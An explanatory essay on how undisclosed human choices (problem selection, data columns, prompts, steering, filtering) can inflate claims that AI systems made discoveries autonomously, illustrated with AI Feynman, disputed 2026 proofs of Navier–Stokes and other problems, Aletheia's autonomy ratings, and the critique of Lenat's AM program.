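# Detecting designer smuggling in claims of autonomous AI scientific discovery

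## What designer smuggling is and where it can enter

Since the 1970s, researchers have written programs meant to make scientific discoveries. Early ones mostly rediscovered known results. The BACON series, for example, found Kepler's third law and the ideal gas law in tables of numbers, as Bridewell (2010) recounts in *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery*. Systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now prove theorems that nobody had proved before. In both cases, a reader may wonder how much the program found and how much people had already put in.

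One example is AI Feynman, a program that Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020. It searches for a formula that fits a table of numbers. One of its tables has columns for the force between two bodies and nine other quantities: two masses, six position coordinates and Newton's gravitational constant. From these the program recovers Newton's law of gravitation. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, point out that such a table comes late in the scientific work. Newton had to posit that only these quantities matter, that a constant ties them together, and that one body can act on another with no medium in between. Whoever chose the columns had already settled all of this. The table has no column for colour or temperature, and no rows from the neighbourhood of a very large mass, where Newton's law needs correcting.

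Designer smuggling means human choices, undisclosed or unnoticed, that supply part of a discovery credited to an AI system. It can be unintentional. For example, a designer who learned Newton's law at school will pick the right data columns without thinking about it. The phrase is an informal label for an old criticism, which David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made in 1992 about the discovery programs of the time. The criticism was familiar by the time Langley (1998), who had built several such programs, answered it in *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge*. He identified five steps at which developers or users can influence a program, and recommended that they do so. He then described the part that humans played in each of seven new discoveries. On that view, human help is good practice, and it becomes a problem when a discovery claim (a public statement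 that a named system found a named result with a stated degree of independence) omits it.

### Correct, new, and whose?

News of an AI discovery usually implies that the result is correct, that it is new, and that the system produced it. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the proof shows that they sometimes "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some point. The proof's correctness was relatively easy to establish because OpenAI certified it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, writes that this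 all but guarantees the proof is correct. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the intended one, a point that Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, raises about a later proof.

Whether the result was new depends on what one compares it with. Nobody had resolved the problem before, but the approach, called forcing, came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. General measures of novelty don't help much here. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) review several, such as the number of bits needed to encode a finding under the current model, or its distance from known findings inside a neural network. They conclude that each captures only a small aspect of what scientists mean by new.

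The origin of the proof is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI heard about progress he and Levent Alpöge had made on a related problem and then adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this, saying, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." Howlett reports that the two methods are similar and that it is notoriously hard to trace where an AI's mathematical ideas come from. The Lean certificate cannot be used to settle the dispute because it would be identical under either account.

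Descriptions of a single result can also credit an AI with different degrees of independence. In November 2026 Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old question about prime numbers. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), he said he discovered a proof while "working with Claude". The headline of The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026) credits Claude with the solution, while the summary beneath it says Claude helped.

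### Ten places where people choose

Human choices can enter at any of the following points. Some of the examples are real and some are invented.

- Problem choice: someone decides what the system will work on, perhaps with a hint that the problem is ripe. OpenAI wrote, in a passage that Willison quotes on his weblog, that rumours and a jump in its model's performance prompted it to try every open Millennium Prize problem.
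- Representation: someone picks the variables, concepts and notation. STAHLp, a 1986 program that reconstructs the discovery of oxygen, treats a gas as one more substance that can react. Most chemists in continental Europe before Lavoisier would not have let air into a chemical combination at all. With the right representation, writes Epstein, in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery*, discovery becomes "nearly effortless".
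- Data selection: someone decides which facts go in. STAHLp starts from two. Chemists of the time also knew that mercury gives off coloured fumes when nitrous acid touches it, and Battleday and Gershman think that adding such facts might have changed the program's conclusion.
- Rules or operators: someone fixes the moves the system can make. Together with the representation, these set its search space, meaning all the candidate answers it can express and reach. AI Feynman looks for symmetries and low-degree polynomials because known physical laws tend to have them.
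- Score or verifier: someone decides what makes a candidate good. A program that packs items into bins, and loses a point for every bin it uses, will evolve towards tight packing. Had its designers cared about speed, another candidate might have won.
- Prompts: someone words the request. OpenAI gave some groups of agents the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that call for a proof, and other groups the versions that call for a disproof. Handing out only the second kind would have told the agents which way the answer fell.
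- Steering during the run: someone reads the work so far and nudges it. A mathematician types "the second idea looks better" in hour three, and the finished proof carries no sign of it.
- Filtering: a person, or the harness (the code around a model that prompts it, runs its tools and passes its outputs on), throws candidates away. A chemist strikes 195 of 200 suggested compounds off a list as unstable, and the announcement praises the system for five good ones.
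- Choice of what to report: someone decides which runs the public hears about. OpenAI disclosed that its agents sent 4.9 million messages across all the problems they attempted, 2.7 million of them on Navier–Stokes. With the smaller figure alone, readers could not have guessed at the rest.
- Interpretation: someone decides what the output amounts to. OpenAI's proof settles the prize problem as the Clay Institute wrote it. Many experts, according to Scientific American, picture the problem without the ingredient on which the forcing method depends, and some may say that the real question is still open.

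The designer's early choices are harder to detect than later filtering. A well-chosen set of variables looks like part of the problem statement, whereas filtering leaves rejected results that someone could ask to see.

### Forking paths and preregistration

In statistics, "forking paths" are the many reasonable choices a researcher could have made differently had the data looked different. An analyst might have to decide whether to drop extreme values, which of two age groups to study, and whether to measure an effect after a week or a month, which makes eight possible analyses. The analyst runs only one, in good faith, but chooses it after looking at the data, and would have chosen another if the data had been different. Readers see a single test, but up to eight analyses could have produced a publishable result by chance. AI runs fork in the same way, and more often. If the first output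 had looked dull, the team might have reworded the prompt, let the run continue overnight or tried a newer model, and each choice would have seemed sensible.

Preregistration closes some of the forks. Researchers put their hypotheses, procedure and analysis into a dated public record before they see any results, so that others can compare the plan with the report. Regulators and journals require it for clinical trials. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that other fields have been slower to accept it because of the extra work. They want AI systems to register every hypothesis in a machine-readable repository before a simulation or automated experiment begins, which software could do with one automatic call. They worry that a system that invents and tests hypotheses in a loop could multiply selective reporting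 by orders of magnitude. But preregistration doesn't affect choices already built into the plan. A team could register the gravity table and run AI Feynman exactly as promised, but the team would still have supplied the table's columns.

### The dispute over autonomy

Suppose an evaluator finds human choices at six of the ten points. Whether the discovery still belongs to the system depends on what autonomy requires, and people who study AI in science disagree about that.

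On the strict view, any human framing makes the AI a tool. Much of the reasoning comes from Battleday and Gershman, who distinguish the "easy problem" of science, which is to optimise something a person has already specified, however hard the engineering, from the "hard problem" of coming up with the thing worth optimising. In 2024 they judged that only humans could do the second. Bisht and colleagues take a similar view of the natural sciences, where they say an autonomous system would choose the problem, form and revise hypotheses, run the experiments and communicate the results, all without meaningful human involvement. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, falls short of this standard because scientists had stated its problem fifty years earlier and had an unambiguous way to score the answers. The running example Bisht and colleagues use is the search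 for solid battery electrolytes. A program can generate materials to meet almost any property that its users name, but people decide beforehand whether to name conductivity or ease of manufacture, based on their judgement of what is holding the field back.

They leave mathematics out of their argument because a proof checker returns a result within seconds, and they don't dispute claims of autonomy there. This doesn't quite fit their definition. A fast checker can detect a system's errors, but people can still choose the problem for the system, as OpenAI's staff did with Navier–Stokes.

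One counterargument is that human scientists also inherit their problems, notation and training. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, build their case on Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who discovered pulsars in 1967 as a second-year doctoral student. She was assigned to monitor the output of a new radio telescope and noticed some "scruff" on the chart that didn't match the rest of the sky. She could not say what it was but kept collecting data, and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, and others worked out what it meant. It would still be unreasonable to conclude that she discovered nothing. Duede and Friedman argue that a discovery must reveal or bridge a gap in knowledge, regardless of the discoverer's competence or self-awareness.

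Duede and Friedman apply this to the bin-packing program mentioned above. Researchers wrote a scoring function, a store for good candidates, and a program with one function missing. A language model filled in the missing function, the researchers' code scored the result, and the cycle repeated about a million times. This produced a rule for packing items as they arrive that nobody had considered before: pack tightly, but avoid leaving gaps too small to use. Duede and Friedman credit the AI system with discovering the rule, but add that this doesn't make it a scientist or a candidate for prizes.

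Bisht and colleagues answer part of this. They accept that individual scientists are biased and often wrong, but they compare AI with science as a whole, which has peer review, replication and rivals eager to find mistakes. They argue that asking a second AI is a poor substitute for these checks. To test this, they gave 12 leading models the text of about a hundred papers and asked for new hypotheses. On the materials-science papers, answers from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from a single model. This is a fair argument for outside checking, but it doesn't show that a particular result came from the people who framed the problem.

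Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, tried to turn autonomy into a checklist. An autonomous agent in their sense works in an open-ended mathematical language, produces proofs that others can verify, and can tell a new theorem from one that follows easily from what it knows. It proposes its own theorems and definitions, selects a few as its discoveries, gives reasons for the selection, and can lay out a research programme. Independent criteria should validate its choices, and it should keep making discoveries when its results are added to its knowledge. The agent may inherit its starting knowledge, as long as it goes beyond it. The checklist is still demanding, since a doctoral student who proves one conjecture set by an adviser would probably miss several items. It is also hard to apply. When the researchers had three AI models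 rate existing systems against it, the ratings were split between yes, no and partly on whether AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs against a score, can recognise a new result.

Barkeshli and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, outside narrow domains where discovery is a search through a predetermined space. That claim is now out of date. In September OpenAI's agents produced their proof on Navier–Stokes, which does not fit that exception. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that succeeded, and they had their resolution some 88 hours after the first agents started. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he formalised in Lean according to Yates, followed in November. He describes it as work done with Claude, so it is weaker evidence of what an AI can do alone.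 Whether the OpenAI agents worked on their own is less clear. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes them, in one sentence, as autonomous and as under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The sceptic whom Barkeshli and colleagues describe can still maintain that people make every such discovery with AI as a tool. The new results have less bearing on the argument Bisht and colleagues published in May, because it concerns laboratories and these results are mathematics.

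Neither rule is much use to an evaluator. The strict one would make Bell Burnell merely Hewish's instrument, while a rule that inherited framing never counts against a discoverer would credit AI Feynman with discovering gravity. The two cases differ in what the people who framed the problem knew. Nobody who set up the telescope knew that pulsars existed, whereas whoever drew up the gravity table knew Newton's law. Krenn and Champion describe a more extreme case, in which an AI system produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that are, in theory, more sensitive than existing plans. After half a year of study, the researchers could verify the designs by calculation but could not explain why they work. They had chosen the goal, but they can hardly have slipped in an idea that they didn't understand.

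The working test is to ask, for each human choice, whether the result would still have appeared if someone who did not know the answer had made that choice. The choice of columns for the gravity table almost certainly fails. The bin-packing researchers did not know the winning rule when they wrote the scoring function, so that choice passes. Knowledge of an answer comes in degrees, since a person may know only that a solution exists, or its direction, or the method that produces it. OpenAI's prompts pass on direction, because they covered both proof and disproof. Its choice of problem is harder to judge, because someone who has heard a rumour of progress already knows a little about the answer.

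## Stating the claim and listing every human input

An evaluator can't apply that test to a headline like "AI solves Navier–Stokes", which could describe a chatbot that answered one question overnight or a company that spent millions of dollars steering thousands of agents. To check the claim, the evaluator needs to know the system, the result, which stages took place without people, and the point of comparison.

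In the Navier–Stokes case, the phrase "an internal model" covers only part of the system. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an internal model that had been in training since 28 August and was still in training during the run. Partway through, staff replaced it with a later version. The harness sorted agents into groups whose members could message one another, and gave them a cached copy of the internet and a way to run code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged findings from different groups, and a separate model called GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version.

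The claim should also state exactly what was proved. The Clay Institute's official statement offers four ways to settle the problem, labeled A to D. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force on it always flows smoothly. Under C and D, a fluid can blow up, possibly with the help of a smooth outside force. OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In their proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time even though its energy stays finite. As Awan (2026) points out in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, this leaves open the better-known question of whether an unforced fluid always stays smooth.

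The result ended about 90 years of uncertainty, but it was a shorter step from the literature of 2023 than from the bare problem. By then, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown that solutions to a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can develop a singularity under a rough force. They build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them so that the total has a singularity. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the forces can become rough when added together, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Quanta Magazine describes this roughness as the remaining hurdle and reports that OpenAI's effort relied heavily on the pair's work.

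With the blanks filled in, the headline reads roughly as follows. Between 1 and 5 September 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model, with access to the published literature, extended a known strategy far enough to prove statement C. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, moved agents onto it and passed findings between groups. Each part of this statement could be false, and an evaluator can look for the evidence.

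### "Working with", "signed by" and "guided by"

Three announcements from November and December 2026 used different phrases to describe how much of the work an AI did. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge's phrase was "working with Claude", which could mean that he had the central idea and left the calculations to Claude, or that he typed in the problem and checked what came back.

On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude. It settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. The paper gives a counterexample, so the answer is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a post on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), an internal model found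 the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. This account is more informative than the signature, but it leaves out who chose the problem and how many others the model had tried.

A byline mostly reflects the policy of the people who post the paper. The mathematicians behind Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, hold that only humans should sign, because authors answer for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) therefore describe a paper that has a human author even though they credit its mathematical content entirely to the AI. Someone who judged independence by bylines would have no basis for ranking that paper below the Claude paper, but would do so anyway.

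Also on 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of objects in number theory called class groups. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work, "guided by" the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Guidance could mean anything from only choosing the conjecture to telling the agents which method to try at each obstacle. Pagano had a different role in earlier work with Google's systems. A group of computer scientists needed a bound from number theory, and he proved one himself. He then submitted the problem to an internal benchmark, and Aletheia found a sharper bound by its own argument.

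None of the three phrases identifies who had the idea the proof depends on. An evaluator should ask who had it and request a dated transcript in which it first appears.

### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

Feng and colleagues think that both sides have reasons to exaggerate. AI companies want to show off their systems, and mathematicians who overstate an AI's part in their work get more attention for it. Their remedy is a pair of ratings, modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. One rating covers autonomy and the other covers mathematical significance. This is how they rate their own results:

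| Significance | H: primarily human | C: human–AI collaboration | A: essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: negligible novelty | | | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1: minor novelty | | | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2: publishable research | Arithmetic volumes; Pagano's bound | Independence polynomials; generalised Erdős problem 1051 | Eigenweights |
| 3: major advance | | | |
| 4: landmark breakthrough | | | |

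A result gets an H if the AI did only minor or auxiliary work, such as a literature search or a routine proof that the human author could have written, or if talking to an AI inspired a mathematician who then had the idea alone. C means both parties contributed something essential. For an A, the AI must have generated the core mathematics "without any essential human intervention". On the other axis, level 0 is for student exercises, level 2 covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, level 3 is for work fit for one of the top five general journals, and level 4 is for work on the scale of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Levels 3 and 4 were empty in March 2026. The proofs on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis would presumably go in level 4.

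Two axes are useful because the word "autonomous" can make a small result sound large. The Erdős problems are questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, some of them open for decades. The headline "AI autonomously solves decades-old Erdős problem" would be accurate for problem 652, yet Feng and colleagues rate it A0, at the level of an exercise.

The autonomy letter is less reliable. The people who built the system assigned it, and it depends on how they interpret the word "essential". OpenAI could argue that its Navier–Stokes result deserves an A because its later prompts contained only the agents' own findings. A critic who thinks the agents would have failed without those prompts would give it a C. The letter also doesn't reflect who posed the problem. Feng and colleagues explicitly set that aside when they give the eigenweights paper an A.

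For more detail they propose a "human–AI interaction card". This is a short table of who did what, in order, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the paper on independence polynomials has five steps:

1. The human authors ask for a proof of an inequality about networks.
2. Gemini Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, returns a correct proof.
3. The authors ask for a harder extension.
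4. Aletheia returns an outline with the crucial ideas.
5. The authors work out the details and find simpler proofs for some of them.

Unlike the letter C alone, this shows that the AI supplied the strategy and people did much of the execution, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement.

But a card starts at the first prompt that worked. The researchers had also given the harder question to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful, which the paper mentions in a footnote and the card omits. The card for the generalised Erdős problem is just as tidy, with about four steps, but when Feng and colleagues later tried to repeat that interaction, they found it "too messy to replicate exactly". For collaborations that don't fit the template, they suggest publishing at least the prompts and outputs that contain the essential new ideas.

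Neither tool records how a result relates to earlier literature. The mathematician Terence Tao set up a community wiki to track AI-assisted progress on the Erdős problems, and some of the solutions first announced as new turned out to exist already. When Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems marked open, they sorted the 13 answers that met the intended question into four categories:

- Autonomous resolution (2 problems): Aletheia found what seems to be the first correct solution.
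- Partial AI solution (2): it was first to solve one part of a problem with several parts.
- Independent rediscovery (4): it found a solution, and people later found another in the literature.
- Literature identification (5): it found that someone had already published the answer.

So nine of the 13 were not new, and "solved an open Erdős problem" could have described any of them when the answer came back. The categories can also clash with the ratings. In their text, Feng and colleagues give A0 to problem 935 as well, though they class it as a rediscovery, so "negligible novelty" can evidently include results with no novelty.

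### A paper "with no human intervention"

The eigenweights paper is a good test of the card because Feng and colleagues make their strongest claim about it. Eigenweights are constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry, which applies geometry to questions about numbers. The formula relates a kind of volume to a function from number theory, and the eigenweights determine the exact relationship. The card has three exchanges. A human asks for the eigenweights for a family of groups called type A, and Aletheia returns a fully correct solution. The human then asks about type C and type D, and Aletheia solves both with variants of the same tools.

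The card leaves out the events before the first exchange. Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang had run into eigenweights in their own research and calculated some examples, but they didn't know how to find all of them. A family whose answer they did know went into an internal Google DeepMind benchmark. At first no model could solve it. The models got closer with more computing time, and eventually one produced a proof that the three mathematicians liked better than their own and put in their paper. The team gave Aletheia the general question only after this.

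People therefore posed the problem, and they chose it when they had good reason to expect success. They can hardly have hinted at the method, since nobody on the team knew the general answer and Aletheia reached it with techniques from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to Feng, Yun and Zhang. But their choice of problem may have contributed to the success, because someone who had not watched the models improve on the special case might have picked a different one. The systems made no progress on their own on most of the research problems in the same benchmarking effort, and Feng and colleagues say that a feel for what AI can do may matter in finding the cases that work.

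At the end, someone judged the first answer correct and decided to go on to type C. Feng wrote the final text, starting from Aletheia's output. Feng had also helped to pose the problem and is a leader of the Aletheia project, so the same person was involved at nearly every stage where a human could make a choice.

"No human intervention" is accurate for each of the three stretches between a question and its answer, but too strong as a description of the whole paper. Feng and colleagues disclose all of this, so the case isn't designer smuggling, though it could easily become so in a news story that quotes only the abstract. It is also unclear from the card whether the question about type C included the solution for type A, but readers can check because the raw prompts are public.

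### How to build an input inventory

An input inventory covers earlier inputs than a card does and includes things that no one typed into a prompt. It has one row for each thing that people or outside sources supplied, and the ten places where people choose are reasonable starting rows. Every row needs a date, since an input that arrived after the decisive idea can't have produced it. Each row also needs a note of the evidence, because a public file deserves more trust than a company's description of a private one. If nobody has disclosed an item, the evaluator should keep the row and write "not disclosed" in it.

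It helps to ask the same question more than once. Buckmaster says that when he spoke to OpenAI on 6 September, they showed him a prompt and told him the model had simply received the problem statement. Later in the conversation, he says, he learned that a team had been involved, that the model had worked on easier problems first, and that someone had used Codex to write the prompt. Quanta Magazine cautions that the parties' accounts of these talks differ. But OpenAI's published account describes the easier problems and much of the steering, so the later, fuller answer is the one to use on those points.

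The inventory below covers OpenAI's result. All dates are in 2026 unless the row gives another year.

| Date | Input | What it could have contributed | What it could not have contributed | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 onwards | Published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | The strategy of combining layers | A smooth force, which the pair had not achieved | The papers, yes; which of them the agents read, no |
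| Up to September | Drafts that Buckmaster and Alpöge put into Codex | Parts of their method, if any of it reached training | Anything at all, if OpenAI's later statement is right | No |
| From 28 August | Training of the internal model, with a newer version added mid-run | General skill, and any idea in the training data | Ideas that were not in the data | No |
| 1 September | Rumour that two Millennium problems had fallen | A reason to start at once and spend heavily | A method, on OpenAI's account | No |
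| 1 September | Choice of all open Millennium problems and a few others | A list of worthwhile targets | A hint that Navier–Stokes was the one to try | Only from OpenAI's description |
| From 1 September | Versions A to D, given to separate groups | Permission to use an outside force, for groups with C or D | The direction of the answer | The official wording, yes; the prompts, no |
| From 1 September | Easier problems, including Euler without a force | A stepping stone | The Euler solution, which nearly 100 agents found in about 50 hours | Not how the agents reached it |
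| 3 September or later | Redirection of agents to Navier–Stokes, with the Euler solution in their prompts | More effort, and a worked example from a neighbouring problem | Outside mathematics, if the prompts were as described | No |
| Before 5 September | Findings from each group, merged by Codex and sent out in new prompts | A selection of which ideas should spread | New ideas, if the prompts were as described | No |
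| 1–5 September | Computing power: about 10,000 agents at once in the successful group, and a proof after 88 hours | Room to try many approaches | A particular idea | No |
| 5–6 September | Lean formalisation by GPT-6 Astra, in 17 hours | Near-certainty about the logic, and perhaps small repairs | The main argument, which came earlier | Yes, by running the file |
| 8 September | Write-up and announcement | Explanation, credit and the choice of what to tell | The proof that already existed | The text, yes; how much people edited it, no |

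The agents finished on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started, so the launch can't have been much earlier than the morning of 1 September. The Euler result took about 50 hours, which puts it on 3 September at the earliest. The concentrated work on Navier–Stokes, once the agents had the Euler solution, therefore lasted at most about 38 hours. The 88-hour figure is correct, but it also includes a broad search.

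The rumour is the hardest input to assess. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares it with computer security, where hearing that a program has a flaw can be enough for agents to search until they find it. He asks whether mathematics now works the same way. A company that hears a rumour of success can infer that a search is likely to succeed, which matters when the search costs millions, but the rumour supplies no part of the proof. Live Science quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing the motive in similar terms: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

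How much the rumour revealed depends on when OpenAI worked out whom it concerned. OpenAI says it "later realized" that the rumour related to Alpöge and Buckmaster, but gives no date. Buckmaster says he emailed a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to say the story was probably about him. The email, as he quotes it, names no equation or method, but he works on fluid equations, so a reader could easily have guessed that the rumour concerned one. OpenAI redirected agents to Navier–Stokes that day or soon after. Its stated reason is the Euler result, which is a good reason by itself, since a solution for a fluid without friction is a natural starting point for one with friction. The timestamps of the email, the Euler proof and the new prompts would show whether the email could have influenced the redirection.

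Buckmaster also found it suspicious that OpenAI's proof used a force at all. Almost nobody else he knew of was working on that route, and he doubted that a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. This point is weaker than it looks, because the official statement includes the forced route, as *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes. OpenAI says it gave versions C and D to separate groups, which would have read in their instructions that a force was allowed. They could have got much further by using the papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

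The merging of findings has received too little attention. OpenAI encouraged the groups to explore different approaches, then used Codex to collect "the most useful insights" from each, and the winning group was among those that received them. If people decided which insights were useful, they were steering the search even though every idea came from an agent, whereas the step belongs to the system if Codex decided. OpenAI's description fits either case. A log of what Codex received, what it passed on and what staff changed would settle the matter.

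The scale of the run is plausible but hard to verify. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens of output (chunks of text, each about a word or less) for all the problems would have cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the 130 billion spent on Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million. The two figures are consistent, but both depend on OpenAI's reports. The cost matters to the question of credit mainly as a comparison, since few mathematicians could have bought the same search and nobody has shown what a search a tenth the size would have found.

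### The question about Codex

Only the row about Codex sessions is in dispute. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for most of a year with the help of several AI models, and they put their drafts into Codex throughout. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

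In its first public reply, on 8 September, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had seen none of the pair's work before its release, and that no one had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also said it was possible, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The company went further the following evening in a statement to the New York Times, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes. It said it was "impossible" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months had influenced the system in any way, including through training. Awan reports that OpenAI investigated the matter and added this denial to its own account as an update.

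The update improves on the first reply because it covers training, which Buckmaster had asked about twice. It also covers the most important period, since the pair's breakthrough came on 15 August, according to Willison's summary, well inside the two months. Read literally, it leaves out prompts from before July and any that Alpöge sent. Those gaps justify a follow-up question, but they aren't evidence that anything leaked.

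Comparing the proofs doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI says they differ significantly, and for Euler the theorems themselves are different, because OpenAI's agents studied a fluid under no force and the pair studied a forced one. Altman said the approaches appeared to differ, which Buckmaster disputes, according to Live Science. Both efforts also drew on the same published strategy, according to Quanta Magazine, so the proofs would be somewhat alike even if neither side had seen the other's drafts. A more telling sign would be an odd step or a mistake that appears in both proofs but not in the published papers.

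Buckmaster and Alpöge can fill in part of this row by reporting the type of account, its settings and the dates of the drafts, which would show which sessions could have entered training. Popular AI explains that OpenAI may train on the content of personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, and that it excludes business accounts by default. Only OpenAI can supply the rest of the row, a record of what the internal model trained on and when.

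The write-up and Lean file that OpenAI released with its announcement are enough to check the mathematics. But almost everything in the table that affects who deserves credit is in company records: the training data, the prompts, the agents' messages and the times when staff stepped in. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts, but they were rivals for the same result, and one of them works for a competitor. An outside mathematician who had access to the prompts and logs, and promised to keep trade secrets, could check most of the rows marked "no".

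## Comparing the report with the program: AM and Eurisko

Some developers, unlike OpenAI in the Navier–Stokes case, release the code or logs behind a result. An evaluator should read these alongside the published report, because a paper summarizes thousands of lines of code in a few pages and may leave out the parts that produced the discovery.

The case of AM established this check. Douglas Lenat wrote the program for his doctorate at Stanford University. AM started from simple ideas about sets and reached multiplication, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, a famous statement about sums of primes. In his thesis, *AM* (1976), Lenat credited these results to a few hundred rules of thumb, and the work won him a major AI award in 1977. In 1984, G. D. Ritchie and F. K. Hanna questioned whether the program described in the thesis was the one that had run.

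### How AM worked

AM began with 115 concepts, such as set, union and equality. It stored each one as a record with about 25 slots, called facets, for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on. One facet held the concept's "worth", a score between 0 and 1000. Most facets were blank at the start. AM did nothing but fill them in, often creating new concepts with blank facets of their own.

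AM kept an agenda of tasks, such as "fill in examples of sets". Each task came with reasons, and the ratings of those reasons determined its priority. AM took the top task and applied whichever of its roughly 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, were relevant. One heuristic was that if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a weaker version of the test might be more interesting. As AM ran, its heuristics could fill in facets, define concepts and add new tasks to the agenda.

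A typical run took about an hour of computing time and 200 tasks, and ended with about 300 concepts. Lenat estimated that 25 of the new ones were winners, 100 acceptable and 60 losers.

### From equality to prime numbers

A chapter of the thesis, which survives as a file called *Results* (1978), lists the tasks in what Lenat thought was perhaps AM's best overall run. Without the side branches, the route to prime numbers looks like this:

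1. AM looks for examples of Equal, a test of whether two structures are identical. It finds very few, so a heuristic proposes weaker versions of the test.
2. One weaker version is Same-size, which accepts any two lists of the same length, such as (a b c) and (x y z).
3. An operation called Canonize looks for a standard form, meaning a function that makes two lists Equal exactly when they are Same-size. AM settles on replacing every element with the letter T, which turns both lists into (T T T). The user names these collections of T's "Numbers".
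4. AM restricts its older operations to the new objects. Tipping (T T) and (T T T) into one bag gives five T's, which is addition.
5. Another operation adds a copy of the second bag for every element in the first. From (T T) and (T T T) it makes six T's. The user renames it "TIMES".
6. AM inverts TIMES. For 12, the inverse gives the bags of numbers greater than 1 whose product is 12: (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3). AM finds such bags slowly, and the user supplies a better algorithm.
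7. AM merges all the bags for a number into one collection, which becomes "Divisors". The user supplies an algorithm for this too.
8. AM defines the sets of numbers with no divisors, one, two and three. It finds nothing in the first set and only the number 1 in the second. The third set, the primes, has plenty of members, so AM raises its worth. The numbers with three divisors all turn out to be squares, and their square roots all turn out to be prime, so the worth goes up again.

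Nobody told AM to look for primes. But a person named the results at three of these steps and wrote code at two.

### What Ritchie and Hanna found

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that AM's techniques were obscure even though its performance was impressive. They worked from the published text, looking for contradictions in it.

The main criticism concerned AM's control structure. Lenat had written that AM only selects the top task and tries to carry it out, over and over. If so, the heuristics must have produced AM's clever behaviour, because nothing else in the program could have. But some of the printed rules could not have worked in such a simple loop. For example, some applied only "after trying to" do something else, so the program needed a memory of what it had just attempted. Lenat explained that AM went through the relevant rules twice for each task and kept a detailed record. A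 further group of rules, which suggested new tasks, was kept in a separate list, and AM ran the whole list whenever the top task's priority fell below a threshold. Lenat maintained that the control structure was as he had reported it and that only some of the rules were complicated.

AM's rules were less separate than they looked. The thesis prints over 240, but Lenat acknowledged that he had often coded several of them as one lump. Counted that way, AM had about 150 rules, some of them very large. The thesis gives the impression that small, independent pieces of advice combined in unplanned ways, but if three rules always ran together in an order Lenat had chosen, he had planned part of the combination.

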